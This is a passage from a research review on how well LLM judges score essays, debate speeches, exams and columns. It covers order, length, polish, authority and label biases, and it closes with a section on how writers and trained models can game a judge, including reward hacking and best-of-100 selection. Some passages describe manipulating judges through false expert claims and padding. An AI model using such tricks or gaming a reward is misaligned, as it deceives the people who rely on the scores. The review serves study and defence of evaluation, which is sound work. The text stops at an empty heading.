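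The average of the two models' rankings correlated with the readers' ranking at 0.76. The standard 95% confidence interval for 57 essays is about 0.62 to 0.85, but the missing ranks make it somewhat wider. Four of the five finalists were in the models' top five, which would happen by chance about once in 16,000 tries. The other finalist, an essay on early clinical trials, came 19th. philosophybear guesses that the blog's many medical readers liked it more than other people would.

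philosophybear nearly published a different result. Shortly before posting, the blogger asked Opus to defend its low score for an entry called "Zone of Interest", and Opus found that the file contained four essays stuck together. Fourteen files turned out to be faulty, five of them merely cut short, and they included all the cases where the models had been furthest from the readers. Without these files the correlation rose a lot. philosophybear then scored corrected versions, added two essays that the first search had missed, and dropped two more that turned out to be faulty.

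Correcting data after seeing a disappointing result can bias a study if the researcher checks only the cases that look wrong. Here the search covered all the files, which removes most of that worry. Any faulty files that remain would probably make the models look worse.

The contest results were public before the experiment, so the models might have seen them in training. philosophybear thinks this is unlikely to matter, but wanted to rule it out by predicting the 2026 contest before its scores were known. No result from that test seems to have appeared.

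### How many readers is the model worth?

philosophybear also ran a version called Opus-Predictor. Instead of judging quality, it had to predict how each essay would do with this blog's readers, and it wrote a short assessment before scoring. Its correlation with the readers' ranking was 0.82. That is higher than for Opus judging quality, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.1).

Readers' scores are noisy, so philosophybear corrected both figures upward, from 0.76 to 0.80 and from 0.82 to 0.86. The correction assumes about 32 readers per essay and a reliability of 0.5, which is based on studies of tasks such as grant review. If 0.5 is the reliability of a single reader, the average of 32 readers has a reliability of 0.97 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the first corrected correlation is 0.76 / √0.97, or 0.77, rather than 0.80.

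The post doesn't give a formula, but its corrected figures fit a single-reader reliability (the correlation between two individual readers) of about 0.25. Perhaps philosophybear took 0.5 to be the correlation between one reader and a huge panel, which would make the correlation between two readers 0.5 squared, or 0.25.

The choice hardly changes the corrected correlations, but it matters a great deal for another claim in the post. philosophybear estimates that Opus-Predictor is about as good a guide to an essay's true popularity as the average of eight randomly chosen readers. That is right if the reliability is 0.25, but if it is 0.5, the model is worth only two:

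| Single-reader reliability | Haiku and Opus, corrected | Equivalent number of readers | Opus-Predictor, corrected | Equivalent number of readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 5 | 0.86 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 2 |

philosophybear suspects that 0.5 is too high, which would favor the top row. The contest's individual votes would settle the question, and philosophybear planned to ask Alexander for the vote tallies.

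### Whose taste the models share

In the June 5 proposal, philosophybear warned that a model told about an audience tends to predict the tastes of a parody of it. For example, it might predict that these readers will love an essay because it mentions Bayesian statistics. Opus-Predictor seems to have done something like this. Its scores correlated at about 0.35 with how stereotypically masculine an essay's content was, but the readers' ranking showed no such pattern, and neither did Opus's scores for quality. philosophybear suspects that Opus-Predictor is better at forecasting votes but worse at scoring essays as they deserve.

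Of the two ordinary judges, Opus also tended to rank essays with odd premises higher than Haiku did, and the gap between their rankings correlated at 0.55 with how odd the premise was. philosophybear's own entry, a review of a friend's soul, was just inside Opus's top third and near the edge of Haiku's bottom quarter. If a website used only one of the two judges, its choice would sometimes change which writers it promoted.

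Scoring cost 5 to 10 cents an essay with Haiku alone and about 50 cents with both models. philosophybear proposes a central collection that would accept one essay a week from each writer and show readers the top 5, 10 or 20 percent. The forum LessWrong could try it first, since it gets only about ten posts a day and a few early votes there can decide whether anyone reads a post. Judging ten essays by each writer would identify good writers more reliably than judging one, though it would not remove the model's consistent biases.

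philosophybear has two worries about relying on such scores alone. First, the models' errors are systematic, so they would repeatedly disadvantage the same kinds of writer. Second, even a model that predicted popularity perfectly would reproduce the crowd's bad taste and give it the authority of a machine. philosophybear also opposes using models to mark students' essays, however accurate the models become, because people who are learning to write "deserve to be read".

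### Debate speeches

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had a larger sample and knew much more about the human ratings. They used 631 speeches that IBM had collected while building Project Debater, a system that debated people. The speeches average 614 words, and each opens the case for one side of a topic, such as banning anonymous posts. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 models the same task.

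Some models agreed with an individual rater as well as another person did, and Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, did better. Larger models generally came closer to the average ranking of the 15 people, but size and general ability did not reliably predict agreement. OpenAI's o3, one of the most capable models at the time, did relatively badly.

The best model also depends on the measure. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B because it used each of the five scores about as often as people did, but it was worse at ranking the speeches. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on physics exams, essays and scientific plots, and likewise warn that a marking system can match the distribution of human marks while failing to rank the answers by quality.

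The speeches differed in quality far more than newspaper columns do. Experienced debaters gave only 152 of them, and software produced the other 479, some with GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, and some by stringing together arguments that people had written. A judge can easily rank an experienced debater's speech above one written by GPT-2.

This makes agreement look better than it would be for columns. If a judge's scores correlate with people's at 0.80 across a varied set of texts, the correlation falls to about 0.55 on a set with half the spread in quality, assuming the judge's errors stay the same size. philosophybear similarly argues that the contest entries were better than most blog posts and that the models would do better on a more mixed collection.

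Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches. Five of the best model judges, from several companies, all rated them above the human debaters' speeches. The researchers think modern models may surpass people at this kind of writing, but no people rated the new speeches. The judges may also have preferred the layout of GPT-4.1's speeches, which were tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of recordings.

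### RAND's comparison of grading methods

A publisher that wants to score essays has to decide how elaborate the process should be. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the American research organization RAND, compared five methods. They used four of them on 235 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, which experts had given a single overall score from 1 to 6. (The other method, which checks off required items one at a time, was for biology tasks.)

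The simplest method gives the model the essay and the experts' own rubric in one prompt. The second has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first. The third splits the rubric into smaller criteria, scores them separately and adds them up with weights. In the last, software searches for the prompt wording that gives the smallest errors on a set of practice essays written by a model. The table shows the average error as a share of the scale, with the best and worst of five models:

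| Method | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric, one prompt | 0.119 | 0.136 |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.125 | 0.152 |
| Separate weighted criteria | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| Optimized prompt | 0.137 | 0.333 |

An error of 0.119 is about 0.6 of a point on the six-point scale. The simplest method did best overall, but it only narrowly beat the rewritten rubric, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the rubric. The optimized prompts probably did badly because they fit the practice essays too closely.

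Splitting the rubric made the results worse for all five models, though only slightly for GPT-4.1. This doesn't rule out scoring objections separately, because Dev and colleagues only tested whether the parts added up to the experts' overall score. They had no expert scores for the parts, so a model could have rated one of them well without the study showing it.

Three administrative assistants at RAND also graded 47 essays each, after some training. Their average error was 0.159, higher than that of any of the five models using the original rubric. Each assistant took about five hours, at a cost of $300, while GPT-4.1 graded the same number of essays in ten seconds for 19 cents. The comparison is weak evidence about people in general, because only three took part and none was a teacher or had expertise in persuasive writing. All the models are from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

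A model can also have a small average error and still judge essays poorly. Imagine that experts give 40% of essays a 3, 25% a 2, 25% a 4, 5% a 1 and 5% a 5. A program that gave every essay a 3 would be off by 0.7 of a point on average, or 0.14 of the scale. That is close to the models' figures, although the program can't distinguish between essays. Publishing correlations alongside the errors would show how much better the models are than such a program.

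### Law exams

The highest agreement is on American law school exams. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's grades with professors' grades on exams in four subjects. The correlation was as high as 0.93 when the model had a detailed rubric. The model was GPT-5, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's page about one of the researchers, *Dan Schwarcz* (2026).

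Eric Posner, another of them, thinks a professor's grade is a poor gold standard. He says in University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that "there isn't an objective grade", only a range of reasonable ones. Professors get tired, and the first exams they read influence how they grade the rest. A fairer benchmark is how well professors agree with themselves when they regrade the same exams later, and the models sometimes came close to that level of agreement.

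The rubric probably explains much of the success. For a legal problem, a professor can list the issues that a good answer should raise, so the model only has to look for them. In the previous section, Claude was similarly good at finding arguments from a list that researchers gave it. Columns don't come with such a list, but an editor would have to write one to measure coverage. Posner also points out that a detailed rubric leaves less room to reward a creative or unexpected answer.

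### When the rubric doesn't say

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 Thai bar exam answers. All of them had the official grading rules and a model answer, but the rubric had a gap.

On ten of the answers, the examiners agreed with one another as closely as three leading models did (an alpha of 0.75 for each group). The other five answers were to a question about when a director's actions bind the company. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the question, and the rules don't specify how serious that omission is. Two examiners treated it as minor and gave 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2.

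None of the 26 models consistently graded like the third examiner, who read the answers strictly. Twenty-two were in or near the range of the other two examiners, and three fell in between. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model with erratic grades, came closest to the strict reading. If the models had split the way the examiners did, about nine of the 26 would have been strict. Over all 15 answers, the three leading models agreed with one another much more than the examiners did (0.77 against 0.36), but only because all three were on the same side of that split.

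Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that choosing the judge that agrees best with a human panel will tend to select the majority's reading. That matters for columns because reasonable people disagree about what counts as answering an objection. For example, Liu and a collaborator disagreed about whether a speaker has to name the opposing position. A model chosen for its agreement with most editors could be wrong every time by the other editors' standards, and asking several other models might not reveal the problem. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one exam question and one strict examiner.

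### Why some studies find models generous and others find them harsh

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found that two versions of ChatGPT generally gave higher marks than university staff did. The study used 50 first-year bioscience essays and seven criteria. Sternlicht and colleagues, however, found that the stronger models generally scored debate speeches lower than people did.

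In the bioscience study, ChatGPT gave weak essays higher marks than people did and strong essays lower marks, a regular pattern that the averages don't show. OpRaise, a larger British project, found the same pattern with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. It used 761 psychology essays from three universities, according to ThePrint. The models chose the same degree class as the human marker only 35 to 65% of the time (University of Cambridge, 2026). According to *AI与人* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the models typically gave a few marks less to an essay that a person had given 75, and a few more to one that a person had given 50.

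A model that pulls marks toward the middle looks generous on weak essays and harsh on strong ones. Suppose it moves every mark halfway toward 62. A class that averages 55 with its teacher would average 58.5 with the model, and a class that averages 70 would average 66.

Some of this pull may not come from the model. An essay with an unusually high mark is often one that the marker liked more than most markers would. If a class averages 62 and two markers' scores correlate at 0.70, an essay that one marker gives 75 would get about 71 from the other on average, and an essay given 50 would get about 54. So even a perfect model would seem to mark the best essays a little too low and the worst a little too high. To find out how much of the pull comes from the model, researchers need a second person to mark the same essays.

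For the debate speeches, the models instead exaggerated the differences between them. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the human debaters about 4 out of 5, as people did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. About three-quarters of the speeches came from software, so the low scores for those speeches lowered the overall average.

Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging 15 ratings smooths out the extremes in the human scores. That could explain why the human scores are less spread out, but not why they are higher, since averaging doesn't change the overall level. The raters may have been lenient toward bad speeches. University markers follow different conventions, and most of their marks fall in a narrow band, typically between 52 and 75 out of 100 in the bioscience course.

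The prompt also affects how high or low models score. philosophybear told the models that 5 meant a typical entry and that clustering scores between 5 and 7 was an error, and Liu told models to choose the lower score when unsure. A finding that models are generous or harsh therefore partly reflects the study's instructions.

A publisher can correct for scores that are too high overall more easily than for a bias toward a kind of writing. In OpRaise, all the models gave higher marks to longer essays with more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary, and the researchers judged them oversensitive to these features. A columnist who answers an objection in one plain sentence could score lower than one who takes three elaborate paragraphs.

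### Agreement on quality without seeing the rebuttals

Suppose readers' ratings of columns depend mostly on style and partly on whether the writer answers the main objections. If the two are unrelated and style accounts for 81% of the variation in ratings, the scores of a model that scores only style can correlate with readers' ratings at 0.90 without measuring whether the writer answers the objections.

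More generally, if a judge correlates with readers at *a*, and readers' ratings correlate with objection-handling at *b*, the judge's own correlation with objection-handling can be anywhere between

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With philosophybear's 0.76 for *a* and a guess of 0.4 for *b*, the range is −0.29 to 0.90. The judge could be excellent at recognizing answered objections, or it could give slightly higher scores to essays that ignore them. The result would guarantee that the judge gives higher scores to essays that handle objections well only if *b* were above 0.65. Nobody has measured *b* for the contest, and it is probably low for reviews of casinos or television sets, which may have no opponent to answer.

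The other studies have similar gaps. The debate speeches all open a debate, so they have no opposing speech to answer, and Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how models judge later rounds. In explaining its ratings, Llama 3.3 70B most often praised speeches for being coherent, supporting their topic and having strong arguments. RAND's experts gave each school essay one overall score. The law professors had already decided what a good exam answer should contain.

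Readers' ratings may be an especially poor guide to how a columnist treats opponents. Readers who agree with the columnist may not notice that the best objection is missing, and a model that matched their ratings would give the column the same high score.

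## What changes a score when the text is altered

LLM judges usually mark down off-topic answers, and they can often recognize nonsense. They are less reliable at detecting false sentences in a fluent argument. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether deleting the answer to an objection lowers an essay's score. Swapping the order of two essays or rewriting one in slang can change scores, though neither should make a difference.

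### How the experiments work

If a judge gives long essays high marks, it may be rewarding length, or the long essays may be better. To find out which, researchers can change one thing in an essay and score both versions.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for LLM judges, uses two types of edit. Some edits change the correct score, so the judge's score should change too. Others, such as paraphrasing or adding blank lines, don't affect quality, so the score should stay the same. A judge has to pass both types of test, because one that gives every essay a 3 would ignore added blank lines but would also miss a missing argument.

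Most edits change more than one thing about a text. Deleting evidence, for example, also makes the text shorter, so researchers need to compare it with a sham edit that deletes neutral text. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) made this comparison for two programs that predict whether a research paper will be accepted. In 93 papers, deleting evidence lowered the predictions by only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the sham deletion did, and for both programs the difference could have been due to chance. Excluding five faulty deletions made one of the two differences just distinguishable from zero, but it was still tiny.

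One of these programs' predictions moved by an average of 0.125 standard deviations, up or down, when evidence was deleted. Without the sham deletions for comparison, this would have looked like a response to evidence.

### Nonsense essays

The most extreme edit removes all the meaning. In 2014 Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. One of its essays begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind."

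For *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) submitted 38 of these essays to a GRE practice website, where the e-rater software marked them. Sixteen got the top score of 6, and all but two of those were 950 to 999 words long. E-rater judged vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words, and development and organization by the number and length of paragraphs.

The company behind e-rater responded with a detector. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) reports that software can flag BABEL essays without affecting a large set of genuine ones, but notes that BABEL is only one way to game a scorer. Perelman replied that no student could have used BABEL in an exam, and that the new e-rater still gave the flagged essays middling to high scores. In one set of 20,000 essays, about three-quarters got a 5.

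The problem persisted in early neural scorers. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), two of them gave a BABEL essay 22 and 18 points out of 30.

LLMs respond much more to meaning. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scoring system built on GPT-5 models with 545 short answers about situations such as a quarrel between two project leaders. The answers averaged 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, but only 1.69 when each was matched with a question about a different skill. The wording of the answers had not changed, so the system must have been responding to whether each answer fitted the question.

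The evidence on BABEL text itself is anecdotal. In Curmudgucation's *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, a blogger pasted some of it into the free version of ChatGPT, which called one passage "semantically unstable" but credited another with "strong philosophical ambition". The blogger didn't ask for scores, so we can't tell whether the praise would have come with higher ones.

### False sentences in good arguments

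Columnists get facts wrong more often than they write nonsense. *ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2025) added factual errors to arguments from ProCon.org, a debate website whose writers cite their sources. GPT-4o replaced 5 or 20 sentences in each argument with sentences that contradicted both the original and the source. For example, it changed a sentence about TikTok's dangerous challenges into a claim that they had caused no deaths. An average argument has 32 sentences, so these edits made about 16% or 63% of it false.

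LLM judges received the arguments with their sources and rated how well the two matched, from 0 to 1. Dhole and colleagues tried seven prompts, including these four:

| Prompt | Original | 5 false sentences | 20 false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Fixed checklist | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Twenty points specific to the topic | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Separate score for each source, plus 15 ratings of argument quality | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

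Scores from all seven prompts fell as the number of false sentences rose. But the score from the last prompt in the table barely changed with five false sentences, and was still 0.73 when most of the argument was false. In a separate test on 25 arguments, the same prompt's ratings of overall quality agreed best with those of human raters. An editor who chose a prompt by its agreement with people could therefore pick the one that is worst at detecting false claims.

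Dhole and colleagues also tested arguments with 2 and 10 false sentences, and found that judges could not reliably tell the finer levels apart. They used 2024 models, and current ones would probably do better. But their judges were given the sources, which a judge that sees only a column lacks.

Reasoning errors may be harder to catch than factual errors because there is no source to check them against. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) altered nearly 150 full papers and found that automatic reviewers failed to detect the faulty reasoning.

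### Deleting or weakening a rebuttal

The most useful experiments on scoring how essays handle objections would delete a rebuttal, replace a strong objection with a weak one, or misstate an opponent's position. No one seems to have published any of these experiments for essays.

The closest evidence comes from debates between AI models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), LLM judges decided whether an answer was correct after reading a debate about it. They did about as well with only the opening statements as they did with the rebuttals too. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026.

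This doesn't mean that judges ignore rebuttals in essays. Once a critic has pointed out a possible error, the judge can check it, and further argument may add nothing. But a judge scoring how well an essay answers objections has to give credit for a good rebuttal even when it doesn't change which side is right.

A direct test would be easy to run. It could start from columns like the invented one that quotes the cleaners' union on the cost of a congestion charge and proposes exempting low-paid workers. The judge would give three separate scores to the original and to four edited versions:

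| Edit | Objection-handling score | Accuracy about opponents | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the exemption but keep the complaint | Should fall | Should not change | Should not change |
| Quote and answer the union's complaint about cameras instead | Should fall | Should not change | Should not change |
| Misquote the union as opposing all traffic rules | May fall | Should fall | Should not change |
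| Delete a neutral sentence of similar length | Should not change | Should not change | Should not change |

If the style score fell along with the objection score in the first row, the judge would probably be forming one general impression of the column. Researchers would need about 200 columns to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change a fifth as large as the spread of the changes. Scoring five versions of each column would cost $80 at the eight cents a score that Peczuh and colleagues paid.

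### Order

Language models that compare essays in pairs can be influenced by which one comes first. No More Marking, the company run by Christodoulou and Wheadon, described a test of this in a post that probably dates from January 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 398 comparisons between stories by ten-year-olds, and swapping the order changed 23% of its decisions. People have much less of this bias. In the company's database of more than 37 million human decisions, judges chose the script on the left 51% of the time.

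Order affects stronger models less, but it still matters. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on pairs of answers to instructions. Swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12 to 15% from several versions of MiniMax, a much larger one. Verdicts probably change mostly when two texts are close in quality, which is when an editor most needs help choosing.

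### Length

Padding a text used to raise its score. Walsh and Ivan cite a study of an older neural scorer in which pasting in a second copy of an essay added 0.93 points on a six-point scale. When Walsh and Ivan duplicated short answers, the average score from their GPT-5 system fell from 3.11 to 2.82. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged.

One kind of padding, a stock sentence promising a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental" approach, raised the average score slightly, by 0.17 points. A columnist's equivalent might be "I take these concerns seriously". These results may not apply to columns, though, because the answers averaged only 54 words. Both researchers also work for the company that runs the test.

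Other judge models still give padded answers higher scores. *When the Judge Changes* measured a bias toward padded answers of 0.55 for the smallest model and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

In studies of whole essays, the OpRaise project found that models gave higher marks to longer essays, and *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Llama models scored short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did. Both can be true if longer essays gain marks from models but gain even more from human markers.

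### Polish

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 20 essay questions and made three altered versions of each, which were meant to keep the content the same. Two open models from 2024 graded them from 1 to 10. The prompt told the models not to penalize grammar, style or informal language, but they did:

| Alteration | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
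|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same alterations barely affected the models' grades for mathematics and programming answers. For essays, some of the drop in score may be fair, because slang can make an argument vaguer. But a penalty of nearly two points would be a serious problem for bloggers, many of whom write informally on purpose.

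Walsh and Ivan found much smaller effects. Random errors in 30% of the letters lowered their system's average score by 0.13 points out of 5. Rewriting the answers from about a tenth-grade to a fifth-grade reading level lowered it by 0.11.

The two studies also report Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, but seem to have calculated it differently. Jadhav and colleagues report a very large d of 4.25 for Llama's penalty for informal language. Their figures imply that they divided the average loss by the spread of the losses, which was small because Llama took almost the same amount off every essay. Walsh and Ivan appear to have divided by the spread of the scores, which gives smaller values. The changes in points are therefore safer to compare.

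Newer models may explain part of the difference in results, and the task probably matters too. Walsh and Ivan's system uses LLMs to look for particular behaviors, such as suggesting ways to resolve a conflict, and a separate formula turns the findings into a score. One could build a judge of objection-handling the same way, by asking an LLM whether the column answers each objection on a list instead of asking it for a grade.

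### Cited authority

No More Marking also told Claude that two experts preferred one of the stories, always naming the one that teachers had judged weaker. Claude changed 75% of its original decisions to match, and its agreement with the teachers fell to 15%.

Labels on the texts can have a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favored explanations labelled as written by an expert over those labelled as written by a human, and both over those labelled as written by an LLM or an unknown author. For creative writing, swapping the labels "new (2025)" and "old (1950)" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4% toward the text labelled new.

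Letting the judge check the facts for itself may not solve this. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an LLM judge assessed whether another program had copied 200 database records correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, but it gave a score of 0.70 when shown a false warning attributed to an expert, compared with 0.99 without the warning.

An expert's opinion is sometimes good evidence, so a judge shouldn't ignore every authority a columnist cites, but it should give no credit for authorities that don't exist. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both LLM judges and people. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that other human errors, either pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting, cause most of the big disagreements between their human and AI judges.

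*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including authority, length and order, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) were highly susceptible to several of them. Writers can also attack a judge deliberately, and No More Marking reversed one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts this way.

### Machine authorship

LLM judges often give machine-written essays very high scores. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for Estonia's school-leaving exam, and a GPT grader gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points. The grader's average for 764 student essays was 18.2, compared with 13.95 from human graders.

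GPT-4.1 may write better exam essays than students do, so this isn't a clean test of bias. People would have to mark GPT-4.1's essays to settle that. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites some other evidence of bias, a 2024 study in which GPT-4 gave higher scores to more predictable text, which LLMs tend to produce.

Labels seem to have the opposite effect. In *The Silent Judge*, swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" on two pieces of creative writing shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 22% toward the piece labelled human. So a judge might prefer machine-written prose and still mark down a text because it is labelled as machine-written. Removing authors' names and labels would fix only the second problem.

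### Sharing the essay's conclusion

A judge might also favor essays whose conclusions it agrees with. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on divisive questions, such as whether the DREAM Act is good for America. Each model answered the questions and judged both debates and short texts on opposite sides, all written by other copies of the same model.

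When the models answered controversial questions themselves and could stay neutral, they usually did. The share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when they compared two opposing texts, and 46 to 68 points lower when they scored the texts one at a time. A model that declines to give its own opinion on a disputed question may therefore still favor one text over the other when it judges them.

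A judge that picks a winner isn't necessarily biased, since one text may be better argued. But Radharapu and colleagues think judges mostly keep their original stance whoever is debating, based on an experiment in which they varied the debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8 to 11% of debates whichever model was arguing, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62 to 65%. These figures show that each judge calls ties at a steady rate, but not that it keeps choosing the same side.

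The paper's examples are more suggestive. The model judges tended to side with "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections, and they favored vegetarianism. Researchers could measure how many points a shared opinion is worth by recording a judge's own view and then having it score essays on both sides that a politically mixed panel had rated equally good.

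### Which remedies help

The simplest remedy for order bias is to run every comparison in both orders. This stops the judge from favoring whichever text comes first, but it doesn't show which text is better when the two verdicts conflict. In No More Marking's test, 23% of pairs would have ended as ties.

The order in which a prompt lists the criteria can also change the scores. Dhole and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 320 short arguments on 15 criteria, listed in three orders. For "global sufficiency", the criterion that covers rebuttals, agreement with experts was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.44. Averaging the three sets of ratings raised it to 0.53, a large gain for two extra runs. The gain may not be robust, because when the prompt included five worked examples, agreement for the averaged ratings was only 0.18.

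Splitting a judgment into parts has mixed results. Dhole and colleagues replaced 70% of the documents retrieved for an argument with irrelevant ones, leaving only 4% relevant. A judge asked for one overall relevance score gave 0.82, while a judge that scored each document separately averaged 0.06. The second judge's prompt was much more accurate here, but it barely detected false sentences. In RAND's study, splitting a rubric into separate criteria made overall essay scores less accurate.

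Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes*, majority voting did not reliably improve verdicts, and mixing models from different families was not enough to make their errors independent.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that debate between language model judges made their verdicts less robust. It suggests that the most persuasive judge can win the others over with a bad argument, or that the judges all build on whichever argument came first.

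In the study by Jadhav and colleagues, the judge penalized style even when told to ignore it. They always included this instruction, so it may have reduced the penalty without removing it.

A publisher can also have people mark a sample of texts, measure how far the model's scores are from theirs on average, and adjust later scores by that amount. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends this and finds that a very small sample is often enough to detect bias on lower-order traits, such as grammar. Higher-order traits, which concern content and argument, typically need much larger samples. Objection-handling is a higher-order trait, so correcting the model's scores for it would take more human marking than correcting its scores for grammar.

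## What happens when writers aim at the score

A judge that ranks essays well can stop doing so once writers know what it rewards. Its rankings suffer little if all writers exploit it equally, but they can become less accurate than random ordering if weak writers exploit it most. When researchers train language models to raise a judge's scores, the scores often keep rising after other signs of quality have stalled or fallen. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same thing happens when columnists are scored on how they handle objections.

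### What a correlation buys

Suppose a magazine receives *n* essays and publishes the one that a model scores highest. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, then

expected quality of the winner = *r* × m(*n*).

Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average essay, and *m*(*n*) is the expected value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. *m*(*n*) is about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred.

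In philosophybear's experiment with a blog's review contest, the models' ranking correlated with the readers' at 0.76. If we treat the readers' ranking as quality, the top scorer of ten essays should be 0.76 × 1.54, or 1.17, standard deviations better than average. The top scorer of a hundred should be 1.91 better, above about 97% of essays, compared with 2.51 for the one a perfect judge would pick.

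### Raising the score and nothing else

If scores are also in standard deviations, a correlation of 0.76 means that

score = 0.76 × quality + 0.65 × everything else,

where 0.65 is √(1 − 0.76²). "Everything else" is whatever moves the judge but has nothing to do with quality, such as a taste for long words, plus chance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score in much the same way, into true quality, bias and noise. Reward hacking, in its terms, is training that builds up the bias instead of the quality.

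Writers who know the judge can add to "everything else" on purpose. The table shows what happens to the magazine's choice in five cases, with the additions in standard deviations of the original scores:

| What writers add to their scores | New correlation | Quality of best of 10 | Quality of best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or the same amount each | 0.76 | 1.17 | 1.91 |
| Amounts unrelated to quality, with a spread of 1 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 1.35 |
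| Amounts unrelated to quality, with a spread of 2 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 more for each standard deviation of lower quality | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 1 more for each standard deviation of lower quality | −0.35 | −0.53 | −0.87 |

In the last row, before anyone aimed at the score, a writer one standard deviation better than average had an expected score of 0.76, and a writer one standard deviation worse had −0.76. The weaker writer now adds a point more than the average writer and the stronger one adds a point less, so relative to the average, the stronger writer scores −0.24 and the weaker one 0.24. The magazine ends up publishing below-average essays, and its choice gets worse as it receives more submissions.

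Weak writers might well exploit a score more, because they have more to gain and because tricks take time away from the argument. But skilled writers might also be better at tricks, in which case the ranking would still be accurate.

Goodhart's law generalizes the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. The 0.76 comes from contest entries by people who wrote for human readers and had never seen the judge. It depends on how they wrote as much as on the models, so it may not hold for people who write with the judge in mind.

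### A hundred drafts for eight dollars

Someone can exploit a judge without understanding it. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that merely selecting among a model's outputs can exploit an evaluator's mistakes, just as training can.

A columnist could have a model write 100 versions of one column and submit the one with the highest score. The versions would probably differ little in quality, since they make the same case. If their quality has a spread of 0.2, while "everything else" varies as much as it does between different writers, then by the same arithmetic the winning version is 1.67 standard deviations above the average version in score but only 0.11 above it in quality. An average column would rise to about the top 5% by score, but only from the 50th percentile to the 54th in quality. At the eight cents an essay that Peczuh and colleagues paid,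 this would cost $8.

The spread of 0.2 is a guess, but style alone can move scores. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) cites four studies from this year in which changing only the presentation of scientific papers, and not the reported evidence, raised the scores AI reviewers gave them.

### Cheap ways to seem to answer objections

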